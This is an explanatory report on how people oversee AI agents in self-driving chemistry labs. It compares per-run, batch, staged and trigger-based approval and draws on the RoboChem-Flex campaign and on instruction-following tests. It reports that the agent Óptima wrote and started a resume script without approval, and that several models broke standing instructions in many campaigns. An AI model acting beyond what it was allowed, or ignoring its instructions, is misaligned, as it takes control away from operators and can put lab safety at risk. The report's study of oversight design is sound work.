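The drawback is that the optimizer must commit to all twelve runs before it has a result from any of them. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, measured this effect in simulated campaigns of 150 runs. The task was to find the mixture of ten ingredients that gives off the most hydrogen, and a model fitted to real laboratory data supplied the results. In one set of tests, the language model o3 chose every mixture, with 20 campaigns for each batch size.

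| Runs per batch | Runs in the initial phase | Campaigns that found the best mixture | Average best output, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 9 of 20 | 92% |
| 5 | 25 | 12 of 20 | 93% |
| 3 | 15 | 13 of 20 | 94% |
| 1 | 30 | 15 of 20 | 95% |

Smaller batches did better, but the evidence is weaker than the steady trend suggests. If batch size made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 9 and 15 would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The length of the initial phase also changed with batch size, and the simulated results had no measurement noise. The average loss from larger batches was small and would matter little to a chemist who wants a good yield rather than the very best one.

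The effect also depends on the optimizer. Bayesian optimization alone reached 41% of the maximum with batches of ten and 67% with single runs. A hybrid of o3 and Bayesian optimization did not improve, finding the best mixture in four of 20 campaigns with batches of ten and in two of 20 with single runs.

Cissé and colleagues note that choosing one experiment at a time is repetitive and fits poorly with how people work. This arrangement suited o3 best, but it is therefore the hardest for a reviewer to keep up with. The chemist can avoid this conflict by approving a small region each time instead of twelve fixed points, so the optimizer can still use every result.

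### Widening the limits in stages

For the heat-releasing reaction, a staged approval might look like this:

| Stage | Highest temperature | Highest concentration (moles per litre) | Runs | Hottest the mixture could get if cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 °C | 0.5 | 12 | 94 °C |
| 2 | 65 °C | 0.75 | 24 | 131 °C |
| 3 | 80 °C | 1.0, with the joint rule | 24 | 140 °C |

The last row uses the cautious version of the joint rule, which keeps the worst case at or below 140 °C. Between stages, the chemist checks conditions written down in advance. For example, a repeated reference run must agree with the first to within 3 percentage points, and someone must have explained every failed reading.

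Approving in stages works well for catching faults in the method. If the instrument is using the wrong protocol, the laboratory loses at most 12 mild runs before a person checks. But even if stage 1 goes well, the chemist still needs the heat measurement before stage 2.

The pause also helps only if the checklist covers the right things. In the contact-angle campaign on RAISE, the operator approved small increments and still missed the faulty rule for failed readings at the first revision. Staging can also waste runs. If the best yield is at 75 °C, the first 36 runs can't reach it.

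### Approval by risk class

Software can sort proposals into risk classes using a hazard the chemist can calculate. For example, it could allow runs with a worst-case temperature up to 120 °C, hold those between 120 and 140 °C for a person's approval, and refuse anything hotter. If the optimizer chose at random from the permitted combinations, about 17% of its proposals, or ten of the 60, would wait for approval. That is close to the one-in-six share at which the campaign would last about five working days.

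But an optimizer chooses each run based on earlier results. If the yield keeps improving as the reactions get hotter and more concentrated, most of the later runs will need a person's approval, and the policy becomes per-experiment approval again just as the runs become more hazardous. This may be a good use of the reviewer's time. The classes reflect only the hazard they measure, however, so a mixture that gives off a poisonous gas at 40 °C would go ahead without review.

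### Triggers a program can test

A reapproval trigger has to be specific enough for software to test. An instruction like "Pause if anything unusual happens" leaves the agent to decide what counts as unusual.

| Trigger | Test for the heat-releasing reaction | Drift it detects | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New material | A bottle's lot number is not on the approved list | A reagent of different strength or purity | A new lot of the same quality |
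| Amendment | The stored limits differ from the approved copy | A wider range, a new objective or another analysis method | A corrected spelling |
| Distance from earlier runs | The worst-case temperature is at least 20 degrees above that of any run a person has reviewed | Small steps towards hot, concentrated mixtures | A region the chemist has already calculated to be safe |
| Model uncertainty | A yield is more than three standard deviations from the prediction | A spoiled reagent or a shifted instrument | A poor model early in the campaign |
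| Repeated anomalies | Three of the last five readings are empty or failed | A blocked pump or a faulty detector | A region where nothing reacts |
| Cumulative quantity | The waste reaches 2.0 of the 2.5 litres | A total that no single run reveals | A container that someone emptied without recording it |

The distance trigger is the easiest to get wrong. An obvious measure divides each difference by the width of that parameter's range and takes the distance to the nearest earlier run:

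d(x) = the smallest value, over all earlier runs i, of √( Σⱼ ((xⱼ − xᵢⱼ) / rangeⱼ)² ).

If the chemist sets the threshold at 0.3 and starts with 12 random runs, a thirteenth random run would exceed it more than 60% of the time, because 12 points leave most of a four-parameter space empty. The same measure would miss the campaign that raised the concentration by 0.01 each time, because each run is only 0.011 from the one before it.

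The version in the table avoids both problems by measuring only the hazard and comparing it with runs a person has reviewed. At a constant temperature, each step of 0.01 moles per litre raises the worst case by 0.88 degrees. The trigger would fire at run 24 and, once a person had reviewed that run, again at run 47. The reviewer would get two requests, each with a visible change, instead of many nearly identical ones.

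Model uncertainty has a similar problem. A laboratory could pause whenever the model is unsure about a proposed run, but Bayesian optimization seeks out such runs on purpose, so this trigger would fire whenever the method explores. It is more useful to test for surprise after the run:

z = |y − μ| / √(σ² + s²),

where y is the measured yield, μ the prediction, σ its uncertainty and s the normal measurement error. Suppose the model predicts 64% give or take 1, and the normal error is 2 percentage points. A result of 55% then gives a z of 4, which suggests that something outside the settings has changed. Even with a perfect model and normally distributed errors, a threshold of 3 has a 15% chance of at least one false alarm in 60 runs. It could also miss a reagent that weakens slowly, because the model adapts to each slightly lower yield. Repeating a reference run is a better test for that.

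The laboratory should also test the triggers, for example by sending the software a series of made-up empty readings, because a pause that has never been tried may not work. Nobody used the stop controls during the Toronto measurement campaign, so that campaign did not show whether they work.

### A prompt when performance falls

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago have used a milder trigger on Polybot, a self-driving laboratory for electronic materials. Dailing explains in *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control* that software monitors the results and prompts the researchers if performance declines. They can then switch the optimizer's strategy or refine the search space.

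The team was looking for a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons, and Dailing reports a 150% improvement over materials made with the previous leading technique. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the rest of the system.

The advisor gives researchers a chance to intervene but doesn't require approval, since they can ignore its prompts. It also tracks performance, which is the wrong quantity to track for safety. In the chemist's campaign, the yield might improve steadily as the mixtures became hotter and more concentrated, and a performance trigger would never fire. Exploration would cause false alarms, because an optimizer testing an unfamiliar region will often get several poor results in a row.

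### The RoboChem-Flex campaign

Möller and colleagues ran a five-day campaign that shows how pauses and renewed approvals work. The reaction uses light to attach a trifluoromethyl group to a molecule. The agent, Óptima, could vary seven things: the choice of photocatalyst and oxidant, the loading of each, the amount of trifluoroacetic anhydride (the source of the new group), the time in the reactor and the light intensity. Each run used 13.6 milligrams of starting material and took about an hour.

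Several checks came before the first run. Óptima showed the operator a sample request, which left out the measurement protocol. It also compared the planned conditions with the capabilities the platform reported. The operator's table allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the reactor's lamp array had only five settings, so Óptima limited the search to those. A separate program on the robot's computer validated each request again and allowed only one active campaign. A technician in the laboratory also had to certify the positions of the vials, because software could confirm that a request named an available vial but not what the vial contained.

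The operator then approved runs in blocks, and nearly every block ended early.

| What the operator approved | What ended the block |
|---|---|
| 20 results: six chosen by the agent for variety, then 14 from Bayesian optimization | The campaign moved to a replacement computer after nine results |
| The remaining 11 | The 17th measurement failed a quality check |
| A retry, then the rest | The optimizer's server timed out after 18 results |
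| The last two | The 19th measurement failed the quality check, and so did a retry |
| One more retry, then the last run | The campaign reached 20 results |
| Eight more, with yield as the only objective | The analysis program crashed on the 22nd |
| A retry, then the rest | The platform began stopping and the 27th run failed |
| Seven more, after a technician had prepared the robot again | The platform became unreachable |

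The quality checks were worth the interruptions. They rejected readings in which the product's signal was too broad. The rejected reading for the 17th measurement gave a yield of 25%, but the same conditions gave 48.5% when the operator had the agent repeat them. For the 19th, two rejected readings gave 27% and 26%, and the one that passed gave 45.1%. If the software had accepted the first readings, the optimizer would have treated two of its best settings as mediocre.

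### A change of objective within the same limits

For the first 20 results, the optimizer maximized a combined score:

score = (yield / 100)^0.8 × (green score / 100)^0.2,

where the green score, which Óptima had defined itself, rewarded lower use of reagents, catalyst and light. The operator then asked for a new campaign that maximized yield alone, and told Óptima to check again before starting it. Óptima recommended five runs followed by a review. When the operator said there was time until 8:30 the next morning, it recommended eight, and the operator agreed.

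The first run under the new objective used 51% more catalyst and 24% more anhydride than the previous best, and the yield rose from 48.5% to 58.8%. A range check would not have reported the change, because every setting was still within the original ranges. An amendment trigger would have alerted a reviewer, who could have asked whether the larger doses were acceptable. The increase may not be due to the new objective alone, because the new result also has a higher combined score than the old one (0.62 versus 0.54).

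### The halt that never fired

The operator had asked for the campaign to stop after five or six empty readings in a row, and Óptima set the limit at five. Such a streak would suggest a broken instrument more than bad luck. The campaign did go wrong, but it never reached the limit.

When the analysis program crashed on the 22nd measurement, the script stopped because this error was not on its list of failures to retry. Twelve hours after the overnight block began, the operator classified the crash as another random measurement failure, added it to the list and had the agent continue. The next five results were 54.5%, 0, 0, 45.8% and 0, and then the platform failed. The technician later advised discarding everything from the crashed run onwards.

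The script had therefore stopped on the first run that the technician distrusted, and the operator's approval restarted the campaign. The operator had reason to expect a harmless fault, since retries had solved the previous two. But the operator had relaxed the retry rule a little further after each fault, and nobody seems to have checked the equipment before this restart. A stronger rule would require someone to find the cause of any new type of error before the campaign resumes. The replacement campaign's name includes "fresh refilled stocks", so the old stocks may have run low or deteriorated, although other causes are possible.

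A trigger set at three empty readings in any five would have fired at the 24th result and saved three runs. It would have worked poorly in the human-directed campaign on the same reaction, where 27 of 50 runs gave no yield. If such runs came at random, 57% of all groups of five would contain at least three of them, and about 5% would contain five. The right threshold therefore depends on how often working equipment gives an empty result, which the laboratory may not know until the campaign has started.

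### What the campaign cost, and where the hours went

| Part of the 128 hours | Hours |
|---|---|
| The platform was running experiments | 34 |
| The platform stood idle for hardware preparation | 45 |
| Other idle time, mostly nights | 49 |

Óptima's model calls and tools took only 2 hours and 16 minutes. Approval did not cause all the idle nights, but a pause can leave a night idle, as the overnight block shows. That block produced one valid result out of eight because nobody was available to decide about the crash. The operator sent 69 messages over the campaign, or three for every run in the final record. Many were questions or requests for graphs, so the operator stayed involved even when approving runs in blocks.

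Möller and colleagues compare the result with a campaign on the same platform in which people directed the Bayesian optimization.

| | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Best yield for the same spending on consumables | 58.8% | 63.9% |

The agent's campaign used 39% as much starting material as the people's and cost 13% less overall, including $110 in model fees. The people found a higher yield for the same spending on consumables. The comparison doesn't show whether approving blocks of runs was better or worse than approving each run, because each side ran only one campaign and the two also differed in who directed the search.

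The count of 23 also leaves out many runs. Möller and colleagues list seven others that are not in the final record, but their session log includes eleven that failed or that the operator discarded or abandoned. A trigger for cumulative quantity should count every run the platform starts, because discarded runs also use reagents.

### Actions missing from the protocol

After the optimizer's server timed out, Óptima wrote a new script to resume from the 18th result and started it without asking. The script stopped at the approved total of 20 and blocked reuse of an old proposal, but the operator had not approved that way of resuming.

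According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the laboratory AI project LabOS, recommends adding a sentence to the AI's instructions that would cover this case: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." He would let the AI carry out experiments while scientists set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results.

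Because the rule requires approval for anything unlisted, nobody needs to predict every bad action. It would catch new reagents, altered methods and improvised repairs. It would also raise false alarms over harmless steps that the protocol's writer forgot to list, such as an extra rinse or a second attempt at a measurement.

How often the agent asks for approval depends on what counts as "explicitly stated". If a protocol lists one temperature, every other temperature needs approval, which amounts to per-experiment approval. If it lists ranges, the optimizer can choose any settings within them, including an unsafe combination. The rule works well for controlling new kinds of action but doesn't determine which combinations of settings are acceptable.

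Putting the rule in the instructions also poses a problem. Cissé and colleagues gave several models an "executive order" not to add dyes to their mixtures and counted the campaigns in which the models followed it to the end.

| Model | Campaigns that obeyed throughout |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, at two reasoning levels | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, at two reasoning levels | 19 of 20 |
| o3 | 2 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 0 of 10 |

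The more recent models did much better, and current ones may do better still. But a model that followed one instruction didn't always follow another. When the researchers told GPT-5 not to consult the literature, it complied throughout in only 10 of 20 campaigns. A laboratory that adopts Cong's rule should therefore also enforce it in software, by giving the agent access only to the listed actions and sending every other request to a person.

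### Four policies for the same 60 runs

None of the physical campaigns described so far repeated the same search under two units of approval, so a comparison has to rest on arithmetic. Suppose the chemist has already set the limits, and the same software check enforces them under every policy. The campaign starts at 9:00 on a Monday, and people work eight hours a day. The other assumptions are:

- Reading one proposal takes ten minutes, whether it arrives alone or in a batch.
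- The three stages have 12, 24 and 24 runs, with a two-hour review before the second and third.
- Triggers pause the campaign three times, and each decision takes half an hour. Two of the pauses fall outside working hours and wait eight hours on average.

| Policy | Reviewer hours | Working days | What a person can catch | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every run | 10 | 9 | An odd setting, or a misread result before the next run | Trends and totals, unless the request shows them |
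| Approve twelve runs each morning | 10 | 5 | An odd setting, or a duplicate within the batch | A measurement fault that affects the rest of the batch |
| Approve three stages | 4 | 4 | A faulty method before the hotter mixtures become available | A poor choice within a stage |
| Approve once, with triggers | 1.5 | 4 | Events that the triggers measure, at any hour | Anything that no trigger measures |

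Morning batches save four working days compared with approving every run, but they save reading time only if the reviewer reads a batch faster than twelve separate requests. Stages and triggers save reading time because nobody looks at most of the individual settings. They therefore depend much more on the limits being right, so the chemist's hours on the heat calculation matter more than they do under per-run or batch approval.

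The result for triggers is also the least certain, because it depends on how often they fire. With ten pauses instead of three, the reviewer would spend five hours and the campaign would last about five days, the same as with morning batches. A badly chosen distance trigger could easily fire ten times in the first day. If the triggers never fired, the campaign would finish in 60 hours, but the chemist wouldn't know whether nothing had gone wrong or the triggers had missed a problem.

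The chemist could reduce that doubt by reading the results for half an hour each morning while the reactor keeps running. This would bring the reviewer's time to three hours without lengthening the campaign. On RoboChem-Flex, a daily reader might have questioned the three zeros among four results, even though the campaign never reached the five zeros in a row that would have triggered a halt.
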